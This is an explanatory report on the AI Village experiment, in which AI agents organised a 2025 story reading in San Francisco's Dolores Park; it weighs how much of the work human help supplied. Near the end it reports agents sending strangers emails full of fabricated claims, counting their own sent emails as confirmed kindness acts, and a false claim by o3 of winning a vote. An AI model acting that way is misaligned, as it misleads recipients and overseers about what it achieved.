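While the agents were searching for 93 invented names, they also had trouble getting real people to sign up. By 11 June, the day after they chose the park, they had made several sign-up forms that the public could not open, according to AI Digest's timeline. This was partly because o3's links were cut off.

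The agents were typing the links from memory. The address of a Google form contains dozens of random-looking characters, and one missing character breaks the link. After dozens of failed attempts, viewers taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V.

Missing characters may not have been the only fault. Google gives each form one address for editing it and another for filling it in, so an agent that copies the address from its own browser can send people to a page that only the agent can open. Something like this may have happened in August 2025, when the agents spent two full days on a form link that worked only for o3. A person found the right address, according to AI Digest's overview of the Village. In June, too, an outsider had to tell Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the sign-up form didn't work, and Claude then went to fix it.

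The agents publicized the event mostly through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account. By July it had over 400 followers, a small following for bringing 100 people to a park, and more than 100 posts, some of them from the earlier charity fundraiser. The agents started publicizing the event before they had a venue, a website or a sign-up form, and AI Digest's recap includes a tweet from that time. They later built a website for *Resonance* with Google Sites and put the slides on it. Claude also made a poll on Mentimeter, a service for live audience votes, but never shared it.

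AI Digest had its own Twitter account, newsletter and Discord server, and the Village had regular viewers. No report of the event records how the people who signed up heard about it, so Claude's tweets may have drawn most of them or only some.

On 16 June, two days before the event, the agents thought they had no confirmed guests. Claude Opus 4 then checked the sign-up form and found eight real responses. The agents could have checked it at any time. According to the timeline, people had been "quietly signing up all along", but most of them probably signed up in the last few days, since the public could not open the forms on 11 June.

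Eight was far short of 100, but these were real people who wanted to come and had left an address.

### Recruiting a host

The agents could not film or speak at a reading in a park, so they needed people there. After the agents gave up on the contact list, the operators told them that AI Digest would supply someone to stream the event on Twitch, a live video site, but that they would have to find a host themselves. Schiavo recalls that the streamer was a friend of the Village's developers.

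The agents looked for a host in two ways. According to AI Digest's recap, Claude Opus 4 emailed two of the people who had signed up, and both agreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted a request on Twitter, and Schiavo answered it first. The recap omits when the other two replied and what the agents then told them. Still, three people agreed with at most a few days' notice, so the event would probably have had a host without Schiavo.

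The timeline lists her as volunteering on 16 June, but by her own account she volunteered on 17 June, the day before the event. Her account is almost certainly right, because her emails are dated 17 June.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied fifteen minutes after she first wrote, asking her to come to the flat area in the south of Dolores Park, near the 20th Street restrooms, by 6:30 pm for a 7 pm start. The plan was for her to read *Resonance* to an expected 20 to 25 people, take their votes at three points in the story and lead a short discussion afterwards. The estimate turned out to be accurate, although it is hard to see what Claude based it on, since only eight people had signed up.

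Claude also mentioned a "comprehensive facilitation guide" with step-by-step instructions, which never materialised, and asked whether she could "chat briefly" that day.

After 17 minutes without an answer from Schiavo, the agents noted the wait, listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered sending an "urgent follow-up". They probably did not know that two other people had agreed, since they were depending on her so heavily. Either those two replied later, or their answers were unread in Claude Opus 4's mailbox.

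The Village's daily session normally ran from 11 am to 1 pm San Francisco time. At 1:25 pm Schiavo wrote that she could help, asked for the guide and asked whether the agents could get on a call. At 1:55 she wrote that she was free to talk whenever it suited them, and at 2:36 that she would be in the park at 6:30 the next day and was just waiting for the guide and more information. She did not realise that the agents had gone offline, and nobody replied that afternoon.

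Many volunteers would have dropped out at this point. Schiavo decided to go to the park even without a confirmation.

She asked about a call partly to see what the agents would do if she pressed them, since she assumed they could not make one. o3 offered to call her, and at one point also offered to go to the park and read the story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent that emailed her.

### Why Schiavo took part

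Schiavo agreed mainly out of curiosity. She describes herself as someone who likes to tinker with AI, and she was in town, free after 6 pm and comfortable speaking in public. She also suspected that other people would mistake the request for spam, shy away from reading aloud, or promise to do it and not turn up.

She thought the event might benefit the agents, a possible motive given her work with Eleos AI Research, but she was not certain that the welfare of language models matters morally or soon will. She says "please" and "thank you" to AI agents as an easy precaution.

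She also had a more ambitious reason, which was to set a precedent. She argues that if people want to cooperate with AI systems in future, it may help to have examples of someone earnestly helping an AI agent when little was at stake, because both people and AI agents rely on past examples when they make decisions. She also worries that if people respond to AI agents only under threat, an agent that needs help will have a reason to raise the stakes.

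This would work only if later AI systems learned how people had treated earlier ones. They could learn this from accounts such as Schiavo's if companies include them in training data, but accounts of one evening in a park would be a tiny part of that data. Schiavo is unsure whether such gestures have any effect and writes that the event was probably not a "hinge of history".

Binksmith suggested in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that people help the agents partly because it is endearing to watch something so articulate struggle towards a goal. This is probably true of the viewers who kept coming back to the chat, but it does not explain Schiavo's first offer, since she was only vaguely aware of the Village when she saw the tweet.

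The agents did influence her, though. The phrase "PRIMARY HOPE" filled her with dread but also flattered her. For a moment she felt like humanity's sole ambassador, and she was uneasy that the flattery, though probably unintentional, had worked so easily. Before the event she had mostly used o3 for everyday tasks. Afterwards she warmed to Claude, which had answered her questions, while o3 had struck her as "a bit of a bossy boots". But she expected to go on using several models much as before.

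### The hour before the reading

The agents came back online at 6 pm on 18 June. They normally stopped at 1 pm, so the operators must have arranged an evening session. Schiavo's long wait for the slides suggests there was no midday session that day. If so, the agents had an hour for their final preparations.

At 6:08 pm the agents sent Schiavo the slides, two posters and a QR code that did not work. The code probably failed because Claude Opus 4 had generated it from the wrong file, a mistake that AI Digest's recap lists among the day's preparations. o3 also made a poster, which was a solid block of yellow.

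Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the group's funds and found none. It then looked at Twitter, confirmed the time zone and tried to find a weather forecast but gave up. Claude Opus 4 found a forecast of pleasant weather and drafted backup plans. Both looked up attendance predictions. The recap gives the figure as "21% of 100 people", which could mean a forecast of 21 people or a 21% chance of reaching the target. Meanwhile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted the link to the Twitch stream.

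The reading depended far more on the slides than on any of these checks, and Schiavo got them less than an hour before the start. That left her little time to follow every branch of the story, so any fault in the slides was likely to appear in front of the audience. She emailed the agents to confirm that she was coming, and she and the streamer were in the park by 6:30.

Mobile reception in Dolores Park is very poor, so she also brought a laptop and a Starlink, a portable terminal for satellite internet. Claude's instructions did not cover the need for a connection, at least in the long excerpt she quotes. She used her AirPods as the microphone for the stream. Without a connection she could still have read out a saved copy of the slides, but she could not have reached the agents when the story broke.

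### The reading

As people arrived, Schiavo tried to make clear that she was only the facilitator. She asked in the Village chat whether to begin at 7:05 instead of 7:00. The agents agreed, and she started reading at 7:05.

Throughout, Schiavo communicated with the agents mainly in the chat. Binksmith recalled that they used it to give her instructions, such as to open the slides and read out the story. In Schiavo's account, she took much of the initiative during the event. She proposed the later start, reported the problem with the slides and asked what to do after the story.

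At the first branch point, Schiavo counted the votes and announced the numbers aloud so that the Twitch stream would capture them for the agents. This probably did not work, since agents that relied on screenshots could learn a spoken number only if someone typed it or it appeared on the screen.

The audience chose to conceal Elian's power, but the slide that was supposed to come next made no sense. Schiavo had a read-only copy of the deck, so she asked the agents in the chat to look into it. After some fiddling, they edited the slides while the audience waited, and the reading went on.

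AI Digest credits Claude Opus 4 with the repair in both of its accounts. According to the timeline, a slide was missing content, and Claude Opus 4 rewrote it on the spot. Schiavo writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped most when the plot hole came up. Both could be right if Claude Opus 4 edited the slide while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dealt with Schiavo in the chat, which would fit their earlier roles. She could see the chat but not necessarily which agent had the deck open. The agents' screenshots from that evening should show who made the change.

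Whichever agent did it, this was fairly impressive by the standards of the previous five weeks. The agents had to understand a complaint from someone on site, find the right slide and write a passage that connected to the rest of the story within minutes. But they had also caused the problem, and reading each branch through once beforehand would probably have caught it.

The accounts differ on the second branch point. Schiavo writes that the audience chose to "join the feds", while the AI Digest timeline lists the choice as "TRUST MAYA", the option of bringing Elian's friend into the rebellion. Schiavo's version is more likely to be right, since she counted the votes herself. It also fits her plot summary, in which Elian, apparently working for the regulators, discovers that they are covering up inequality and questions the value of efficiency without compassion. The confusion may have started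 with an agent writing the wrong result in the chat.

The ending is undisputed. The audience voted unanimously to awaken everyone's sensitivity to flux, an option labelled "IGNITE". In the story, this choice gives the citizens more power and forces the city government to be more open.

Schiavo noticed some chuckling during the reading. Binksmith said in the interview that attendees saw mainly the finished product, in which most things worked, and none of the dead ends behind it. That is true of the venue search and the contact list, but the audience did see a typical failure when the first vote led to a slide that made no sense.

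### Who came

AI Digest's recap and Binksmith's interview both put the attendance at 23. The timeline has "approximately 25", and Schiavo writes "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. Adding Schiavo and the streamer to 23 would make 25, but there is no sign that anyone counted this way, and people could easily have come and gone during a picnic in a public park. The better figure to use is 23, though it may not be exact.

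By any of these counts, about a quarter of the hoped-for 100 people came, which was about three times the number of sign-ups Claude Opus 4 had found two days earlier.

The audience was mostly people Schiavo knew, including her fiancé and Rosie Campbell, one of her bosses at Eleos, and others interested in AI safety. One person said they had flown in from Austin, Texas, for the event.

It is hard to tell how many of the people who came had been attracted by the agents. Schiavo does not mention inviting anyone, and people in San Francisco who follow AI safety closely enough to hear of such an event could well know her already. But she knew about it more than a day before it began, and her fiancé presumably heard about it from her. The eight people on the form are the best evidence that the agents had found an audience before she got involved, but it is not known how many of them came.

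### The pizzas

When the story was over, Schiavo asked in the chat what to do next. According to the recap, a viewer suggested that the agents could order food for everyone. In Schiavo's account, the agents decided she should have food as a thank-you. Both accounts could be right, since the agents often took up viewers' ideas. Schiavo asked for cheese pizza because it is easy to find, order and share, though she doubted anything would come of it.

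The agents tried one food delivery website after another but could not order without a credit card. A few minutes later, a man walked over from a nearby picnic. His running group had bought far too much cheese pizza for its annual get-together, and he offered some to Schiavo's group. He came back with boxes from Costco.

It was a coincidence. The agents had not ordered anything, and the runners were sitting out of earshot and had nothing to do with the event. The timing startled people, but cheese pizza is common at picnics, and leftovers are not surprising in a popular park on a pleasant June evening. Schiavo enjoyed the oddity and played with outlandish explanations, such as an AI making fake phone calls to lure the runners away from their food, but she did not believe them.

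AI Digest's timeline reproduces a chat message in which an audience member with the username imago told Claude Opus 4 that the agent had not ordered the pizzas and that "We were all pretty spooked". This was useful because Claude Opus 4 wrote its own memory. It had just been trying to buy cheese pizza, and cheese pizza had arrived, so it could easily have recorded a successful order.

Schiavo's count of three pizzas is more convincing than imago's count of two. Although imago was writing that same evening, Schiavo accepted the pizzas in person and describes three boxes. The recap also lists three, but it links to her account, and the number may come from there.

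The message also helps establish the timing, because imago posted it at 7:52 pm. By then, in less than 50 minutes, Schiavo had read the story, the agents had repaired a slide and failed to order a pizza, and the runners had brought over their own pizza.

The agents kept working for at least another hour. At 8:52 pm, o3 was still struggling to share links. It had spent more than an hour getting one into the chat with Ctrl-V, a shortcut viewers had taught the agents a week earlier.

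### The survey and the second picnic

The agents' follow-up survey received 13 responses, according to AI Digest's page on the following week. If all the respondents had been in the park, they made up more than half of the audience. The survey asked how satisfied people were with the story, but AI Digest's accounts do not include the answers. o3 wrongly claimed to have won the survey's leadership vote. Most respondents wanted the leadership to rotate, and o3 drew up a calendar that put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge from 24 to 29 June and itself last.

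The survey also asked which cake flavours people preferred, because the agents had decided in the chat to hold a second gathering, with cake, on a Sunday. They settled on 29 June, from 2 to 4 pm, again in Dolores Park and on Twitch.

This time the agents had a small budget. Schiavo did not want to trust Claude with her credit card, but she offered to buy the cake, plates and cutlery herself. She would put up $100 for supplies and Eleos offered $250, provided that the agents sent her a list by the Friday evening. They emailed her on Monday 23 June. When she published her account, she was still waiting to learn what they would ask for. She planned to overrule any absurd requests, bring napkins whether or not they were on the list, and make sure that there was cake.

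The record shows little progress in the agents' own preparations. Their attempt to book the park had stalled by 25 June, and the next day the operators gave them a new goal, competing to sell merchandise. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the timeline page for that goal, covers 29 June without mentioning a picnic. The omission is weak evidence that the picnic was cancelled, because 29 June was a Sunday, when the agents did not normally run, and the page is about the competition.

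The picnic probably took place. AI Digest's recap, published in July, ends by describing a first AI-organised event "with an encore picnic!", and its staff would have known if nobody had held one. But that phrase is the only confirmation in AI Digest's or Schiavo's accounts. It is not known how many people came, whether the agents were online, or whether they ever sent a shopping list.

Schiavo was not put off, and a year later AI Digest assigned her as the organiser to help the agents with another event in San Francisco, according to its *Village Echoes*.

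## What the agents did unaided and what people did for them

An operator ended the venue search, viewers taught the agents to paste links, Schiavo read the story aloud, and strangers supplied the pizza. How far the agents still count as the organisers depends partly on the kind of help each of these people gave.

Direction means setting or changing what the agents were trying to do. Substitution means doing something an agent could not do, such as reading aloud in a park. Correction means supplying a fact or fixing an error, as viewers did when they reminded the agents that they had no money. Some help fit more than one category. Binksmith's message about the park changed the agents' aim and told them they could go ahead without a permit.

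Human organisers take direction from clients and hire people to speak or serve food without seeming less competent. An organiser who needs to be told that the guest list is imaginary is doing the job badly. Of the help the agents received, correction is therefore the strongest evidence against their competence, and direction the strongest against their independence.

Kapoor and colleagues make a related distinction in their own experiment, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards or a software crash, and the fifth was needed because the agent lost track of login details it already had. The researchers recorded every intervention, so readers can distinguish the agent's work from the help it received. AI Digest does not appear to have published such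 a list for the event, but its accounts and Schiavo's contain enough to reconstruct most of one.

| Task | Who started it | Who carried it out | Who rescued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Viewers, with suggestions | The agents, who combined a story with an event | Operators, who called a story alone underwhelming (direction) |
| Story | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an outline | Mostly GPT-4.1, then o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 | Binksmith, who challenged o4-mini's nonexistent draft (correction) |
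| Place | o3 | All the agents, without success | Binksmith, who told them to use a park without a permit (direction) |
| Publicity | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nobody |
| Sign-up | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Several agents | Viewers, who taught them to paste links; an outsider, who reported a broken form; Binksmith, who denied that responses had gone missing (correction) |
| Host | Operators, who told the agents to find one (direction) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, who recruited three people | Nobody |
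| Slides | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 | Nobody before the reading |
| Stream | Operators | A friend of the Village's developers (substitution) | Nobody |
| Reading and vote count | The agents, who wrote the branch points | Schiavo (substitution) | Nobody |
| Live repair | Schiavo, who reported the fault (correction) | Probably Claude Opus 4 | Nobody |
| Food | A viewer, who suggested it | The agents, who could not pay | A running group, by coincidence (substitution) |

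Publicity and the slides are the only tasks in which no person appears, and the slides were found to be faulty at the first vote. The agents did at least some of the work on everything except the stream and the reading. But counting tasks is a poor way to measure who organised the event. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted for weeks, while Binksmith's message about the park can have taken him only a few minutes and probably did more to make the event happen.

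### Taking the help away

A better test is to ask of each piece of help whether the event would have happened on 18 June without it.

Without the viewers' suggestions and the operators' criticism, the agents would have written an interactive story instead of holding an event in a park. This is the least surprising kind of help, since people set the goal for almost every AI agent. It mainly undermines the claim that the agents chose the goal themselves.

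Much of the other help made little difference to whether people met. A viewer offered to phone the Oakland library but never needed to. The reminders about money saved some time, but the agents would have learned the same thing when a venue asked them to pay. Nobody came for the pizza, and the reading could have gone ahead without a stream because Schiavo communicated with the agents through the chat.

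Binksmith's challenge to o4-mini probably wasn't essential either. It came about four weeks before the event, which left the other agents plenty of time to find out that there was no finished draft. Around the same time, he also had to step in when Gemini 2.5 Pro could not end a computer session. Gemini had sent more than 40 messages in a row saying it would stop using the computer, according to AI Digest's timeline. Even if Gemini had continued for days, the other agents could have carried on without it.

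The operators also helped less visibly by running the agents in the evening. On the normal schedule, the agents would have been offline for six hours when Schiavo began to read. The audience would still have been there, but she would have had to improvise when the story broke because her copy of the slides was read-only.

His denial of the 93 supposed sign-ups is harder to dismiss. It came on a Friday, when the agents had only two more sessions before the day of the event. In those sessions Claude Opus 4 found the real sign-ups and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made contact with Schiavo. If all four agents had kept searching for the list, as they had for the previous four days, people might have arrived in the park to find nobody ready to read to them. Still, the agents had publicised the event while they believed the list existed, so they might have arranged for a reader too.

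### The host

Schiavo, the host, did the most visible work of any person that evening. Two people from the sign-up form had also agreed to host, according to AI Digest's recap, so one of them could have read the story if she had ignored the tweet.

The event needed someone physically in the park, which no agent could do. Finding that person is an ordinary part of organising an event, and the agents did it themselves after the operators told them to. They asked in two ways and got three people to agree within a few days. This is the best evidence in the run that they could get something done through other people.

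A replacement might not have done the job as well. Schiavo went to the park without a confirmation, when someone less determined could have stayed at home. She also brought her own internet connection, which she needed to ask the agents to fix the slides. The audience might have been smaller without her, because she knew most of the people in it. The agents had found only eight sign-ups two days earlier, including both possible replacements.

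The replacements also depended on other help. Claude Opus 4 could email them only because they had filled in a form, and the public could not open the agents' forms until viewers and an outsider helped to fix them. Schiavo came through Twitter, so the event could probably have survived without her or without a working form, but without both the agents would have had no known host. Considering each piece of help separately therefore understates how much it mattered.

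### The message about the park

The agents depended much more on Binksmith's order to drop the venue search. On 10 June they still had no prospect of a venue, and they chose 18 June for the event only after he told them to use a park.

The event could not have happened on 18 June without the message, but the agents might still have held one before the operators gave them a new goal. Tekofsky writes that in 2025 AI Digest gave the agents a new goal every one to four weeks. This one had already run for almost four weeks, and the next began on 26 June. To hold an event before then without the message, the agents would have had to give up on indoor venues within days.

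The agents had changed course once before, when they switched from expensive rooms to free ones. o3 had also spent time on the city parks department's website as early as 16 May. One of them could therefore conceivably have thought of a park.

But an agent that thought of a park would probably have applied for a permit. The agents did so for their second gathering, even though they had just held one without a permit, and the application stalled. Binksmith's advice to skip the permit for the first gathering probably spared them the same obstacle. Binksmith also decided for them to take a risk, since a gathering without a permit might have run into trouble with the park authorities.

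Kozobarich describes a later brainstorm that makes a spontaneous change of plan look even less likely. The agents, three of them the same models as in June 2025, had a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world. Claude Opus 4 first proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cut this down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had expanded the hunt to include buried time capsules on several continents, sensor readings, surveys of public infrastructure and activities timed across 24 time zones, while o3 drew a flowchart for the data. Each addition made some sense given the one before, but after that first cut nobody proposed doing less. Similarly, in the venue search the agents produced more comparison documents and opened more accounts for phone services but did not get a venue.

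Of all the help the agents received after the goal was set, Binksmith's advice to use a park is the most likely to have decided whether the event took place. Any viewer could have typed "just use a park" into the chat, and perhaps one did, but the agents did not reliably act on what viewers told them. They kept searching for the contact list after several viewers had told them that it did not exist. They may have followed Binksmith's advice only because it came from an operator.

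### Limits that the operators had set

Some of this help made up for restrictions the operators had imposed. For instance, an operator logging an agent back in to Google was substitution, but it was needed only because AI Digest had withheld the password.

The agents found pizza delivery websites and tried to order that evening, but failed because they had no credit card. Their failure is little evidence of whether they could have ordered a pizza with one. Schiavo later suggested giving Claude a prepaid card "just to see what happens".

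Money would have mattered even more for the venue. With $1,000, the agents might have booked one of the three places that o3 found on the first day of the search, and never needed Binksmith's message. They might also have chosen a room that was too small or failed to complete the booking form. A lack of money doesn't explain why they overlooked parks, which were free.

In their app experiment, Kapoor and colleagues separated the interventions required by Apple's rules from those that reflected a weakness of the agent. Under this approach, the agents' weaknesses would include the contact list, the links typed from memory and the repeated failure to look at the sign-up form, but not the pizza, the missing phone or the text-message code that stopped o3's invitation on Partiful. How to classify the venue search is a matter of judgement. Kapoor and colleagues had the same difficulty with a software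 crash in their experiment, which they counted as an infrastructure fault.

The two-hour day was another such limit, and it inconvenienced volunteers. Schiavo's three emails went unanswered because the operators had not scheduled a session and the agents were offline, not because the agents were careless.

### Distractions and curiosity

The open chat also made the agents' task harder. Viewers asked them for emails about budgies, encouraged them to look at pictures of cats and spread something called the "Liberation protocol", according to AI Digest's recap. In the timeline, the agents lost hours to viewers who posted GitHub repositories about "AI consciousness liberation", probably as part of the same campaign. One viewer proposed that the agents keep personal diaries, and o3 wrote at least one entry. AI Digest could not decide whether a diary would help an agent's memory or just take up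 its time.

Nobody has worked out whether viewers saved the agents more time than they wasted. This should be possible with AI Digest's dataset, which labels each chat message with its speaker and time and records what the agents did on their computers afterwards. A researcher could count how many viewers' messages led to progress and how many distracted the agents. The same data would allow a much fuller count of human help than the published accounts give, although help given outside the chat and the agents' computers, such as finding someone to run the stream, would leave fewer traces.

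AI Digest closed the chat to viewers midway through the next goal. Tekofsky reports that the agents then made $200 selling merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and gained 98 newsletter subscribers, and describes these achievements as "almost fully autonomous". So agents could get results without people advising them in the chat. But many of the later agents were newer models, and none of these tasks required gathering a crowd at a set place and time.

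Tekofsky adds that the Village's viewers were often the audience and customers for the later goals. This was probably true in Dolores Park too. Schiavo took part mainly out of curiosity about AI, and she suspected that the others did too. Unknown human writers with no money would have struggled to attract 23 people, one of whom flew in from Texas, to a reading of a story like *Resonance*.

This interest helped the agents attract and keep an audience, which would otherwise have depended more on good publicity or a good story. Unlike a correction, it was not given to rescue the agents. It also made the audience more forgiving. People who have come to see what AI agents can do may enjoy watching them repair a broken slide, which an ordinary audience would just wait through.

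### Was it the first AI-organised event?

AI Digest's recap calls the gathering "the first ever AI-organised event". The same text appeared on Substack as AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*. Tekofsky is more careful in her review of 2025. She writes that the agents brought 23 people together "with active human participation in chat", calls such agents "semi-autonomous", and says the event was "probably" the first.

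Her description fits the evidence better, but "in chat" is too narrow because it leaves out the person running the stream, the evening session and everything Schiavo did in the park. "Participation" also understates an operator's decision about where the event should be.

The recap gets most of the details right. It credits the agents with creating the slides, sign-up form and website, recruiting the host, and announcing the date and time. The agents did these things, though often with help. The list leaves out the place, and the recap states further down that the operators asked the agents to pick a park. A reader who saw only the title on Substack would not learn this.

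Kapoor and colleagues make the strongest claim for the Village's autonomy, labeling the human role "Setup-only" in their survey. Their other labels include "Monitoring" and "Collaborative", which they use for a project in which an engineer worked with Claude to rebuild a web framework. The June 2025 event was closer to "Collaborative". The "Setup-only" label may refer to the Village after the chat closed, because the achievements listed beside it are word games, a newsletter and the progress of models in late 2025. They also warn that results can overstate an agent's autonomy if nobody carefully documents the interventions.

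Even if the agents did organise the event, it is hard to show that it was the first of its kind, because earlier cases exist under a loose definition. NYU ITP, an art and technology programme at New York University, hosts a description of *24h HOST*, a 24-hour party in which AI "automates the event" through a human host. Guests registered on a website, and software analysed their online profiles and assigned each a time. An image on the page dates from 2018, long before the Village existed. As in Dolores Park, a person carried out a program's plans on site. But artists had designed the software for *24h HOST*, while the Village's agents were general-purpose models that had to work out what a party needed.

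In another precedent, a university museum in North Carolina asked ChatGPT to curate an exhibition from the museum's collection. The exhibition ran from September 2023 to February 2024 (Nasher Museum, *Act as if you are a curator*, 2023). Dickey's *Act As If You Are a Curator* lists ChatGPT as the curator, "with support from" four people, and credits four more with research support. If choosing the content counts as organising, ChatGPT organised this exhibition almost two years before *Resonance*. But the museum already had the building, the works and the visitors, while the Village's agents had to find nearly everything.

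Simulated events predate the Village. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* describes a virtual town whose characters, run by language models, planned and attended a Valentine's party. No human guests had to turn up, so this is a precedent only for the planning.

Under a strict definition, in which the agents must secure the venue and pay for everything, the gathering in Dolores Park does not qualify as "organised" by agents, whatever its date. A summer party in San Francisco might. The company GatherMind advertises it as the "first event fully organized and executed by agentic AI". According to GatherMind's *Our AI threw its own party*, the company's system booked a gallery and seven other vendors in 22 days, paid the bills and managed a list of 20 guests. This is marketing and deserves little trust without other evidence.

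More narrowly, the event may have been the first at which people met in person because general-purpose AI agents had planned it, publicised it and recruited a host. None of these examples clearly contradicts that, but nobody keeps a register of such events, and neither the recap nor Tekofsky mentions a search for earlier ones. The evidence seems to support "probably" at most, and only under this narrow definition. Stating the human role alongside the claim would also help. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* does this briefly for a later networking event, describing it as organised by seven agents and "overseen by three humans".

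### What one run can show

The event happened once, which proves that something like it can happen but is very little evidence of how often it would. With one success in one attempt, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5%, or one in forty, to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues likewise distinguish feasibility from reliability, and they recommend reporting success rates over many attempts where possible.

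The event's success is also debatable. The goal was to celebrate with 100 people, and 23 came. The run shows that agents with this much help can get about two dozen people to a park, but not that they can reach their goal.

There is also a selection effect, because people tend to retell the striking results. AI Digest gave the agents 16 goals between April and December 2025. If each goal had only a 10% chance of producing a striking result, the chance of at least one would still be above 80%. The Village did better than that, but a reader who has heard only about the picnic would not know how the other goals went.

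More runs would not show what caused the result unless AI Digest changed something between them. It could have run the same agents with the chat closed, without o3, or with $1,000. It could also have asked a few people to organise the same event under the agents' limits. Without such comparisons, the estimates of how much each piece of help contributed are educated guesses.

An agent's accumulated memory makes it even harder to generalise from a single run. Tekofsky reports that during the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept recording errors on its screen as software faults, and came to expect that its next misclick would be one too. A fresh copy of Gemini might not have developed this habit. Similarly, if o3 had made a different remark in early June, all four agents could have avoided searching for the contact list, and the event might have drawn more people or had better slides.

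Cost alone would not rule out repeating the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues put the Village's spending at about $50,000 a year, or less than $5,000 for 33 days, and this run probably cost less because it had only four agents. The bigger difficulty is that the first event changed the conditions for later ones. New agents can read about Dolores Park online and choose a park from the start, and people in San Francisco may be less curious about a second AI-organised gathering.

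## The park cleanup and the second San Francisco event of 2026

AI Digest later gave the agents at least two more goals that depended on people showing up in person: a park cleanup in February 2026 and an event in San Francisco that June. By then the agents were newer models. Viewers could no longer write in their chat, and the agents were no longer allowed to contact strangers freely.

### Closing the chat

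Sources differ on when viewers lost access to the chat. Binksmith writes that they could post from April to August 2025. Tekofsky puts the change midway through the merchandise contest, which ran from 26 June to 15 July according to AI Digest's timeline. Her account is more specific, and she also describes July to September as a period with no people in the chat.

But Binksmith's reason for the change fits August better. He says that the early agents needed hand-holding and that more capable models could soon act independently. In early July the Village still had the four agents that organised the reading in Dolores Park, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 didn't join until 18 August. The date of the last viewer message in the chat log would probably settle the matter.

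AI Digest wanted to be confident that any strategy the agents followed was their own. Outsiders can still email the agents, but Binksmith says they rarely do, and that the agents often don't read the emails. The operators now typically send one message to start a goal and one to four steering messages a week, during which the agents run for 20 hours.

### Emails that nobody had asked for

The restrictions on whom the agents could contact came later, after two rounds of unwanted emails. In the first, in autumn 2025, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing fabricated claims, to charities and games journalists.

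Some of these emails promoted a daily puzzle game. Tekofsky read the emails and found that the agents mostly began accurately but started inventing things after five or ten emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails in the autumn campaign, all truthful. AI Digest did not yet forbid such emails, perhaps because most of the addresses were also invented and few people received one.

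The second round reached more people. On 22 December the operators asked the agents to do random acts of kindness and to count only those the recipient confirmed appreciating. The agents instead counted the thank-you emails they sent to programmers and teachers. They used a routine called "Law M", which included checking the Sent folder, to verify that each email had gone out. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), but only one recipient, who ran a chair-caning business, had clearly welcomed the message.

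One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded with a furious public post. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the incident from the Village's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote and sent six paragraphs of praise over several short computer sessions. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also received one of the emails and replied only "Stop."

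Willison argued that AI Digest had misunderstood the problem by concentrating on the errors in its November post about the autumn emails. He objected to agents writing to strangers at all without a person reviewing the message first. The email to Pike supports his objection, since it contained no obvious fabrication and still angered Pike. Binksmith replied that he should probably have changed the agents' instructions when they began emailing charities.

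On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Later that day he extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, which the agents had just begun preparing as a substitute for the emails.

The operators introduced the approval rule on 14 April 2026, when they gave the agents a tool for requesting permission. According to AI Digest, a bug lost the first day's requests. An agent now has to submit the recipient and the content before it contacts a stranger or posts on a website meant for people. Binksmith explains that the operators approve a request if they expect the message to provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Before the rule, the agents often overestimated the value of their messages or didn't consider it. They don't need approval to reply to someone or to contact AI systems outside the Village.

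The rule depends on the agents' cooperation because they still have email accounts and browsers. Willison made the same point about the December ban, noting that an agent with its own computer could open a free email account elsewhere.

Under this rule, the agents in June 2025 would have needed permission to send all eight of their emails to venues and to post Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tweets. They could still have written to the two potential hosts on the sign-up form, because those hosts had contacted them first.

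### Two parks

The cleanup took place after the December ban and before the approval tool. On Monday 9 February 2026, the operators told the agents to adopt a park and get it cleaned. The agents had until Friday to organise it. They started with complaints to 311, the service residents of New York and San Francisco use to report problems such as litter. They used these complaints to choose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco, where the audience had heard *Resonance* eight months earlier.

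The data were only a rough guide to which parks were dirty. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* lists 260 litter complaints for Devoe Park, but Claude Haiku 4.5, in a chat message on the same page, attributes them to the park's whole zip code. The agents had found 23 cases in 30 days for Mission Dolores. Still, they picked two real places on the first day and gave a reason, while the 2025 agents spent almost four weeks without settling on one. The new goal made this easier because finding a park was part of it.

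The agents then made formal requests for human helpers at both parks, and nobody answered. They prepared intake systems, safety protocols and templates for photographic evidence while there was still no working way to sign up. They had trouble with Google Forms again, spending hours trying to find out which agent owned the form and how to read the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept posting links that failed. They also planned to use Twitter accounts that turned out not to exist or not to be publicly visible.

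Their articles worked better. Someone who volunteered for Mission Dolores said an article about why parks stay dirty had drawn them in. Another person, bearsharktopus-dev, whom AI Digest's summary also calls Alice, offered to spread the word on the blogging site Tumblr and later gathered a group of four for Devoe Park. On the Thursday she reported cleaning a park in Philadelphia, with before-and-after photographs. This was the project's first documented cleanup, and no agent had asked her to do it.

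The same day, two days before the planned gathering, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that all the documents for Devoe Park gave the wrong address. Volunteers who followed them would have gone to Fort Independence Park, three miles away. The agents had copied the address into dozens of files in several repositories (shared folders of code and documents), so they had to correct each file. On Friday they also fixed a calendar file that again showed the wrong date.

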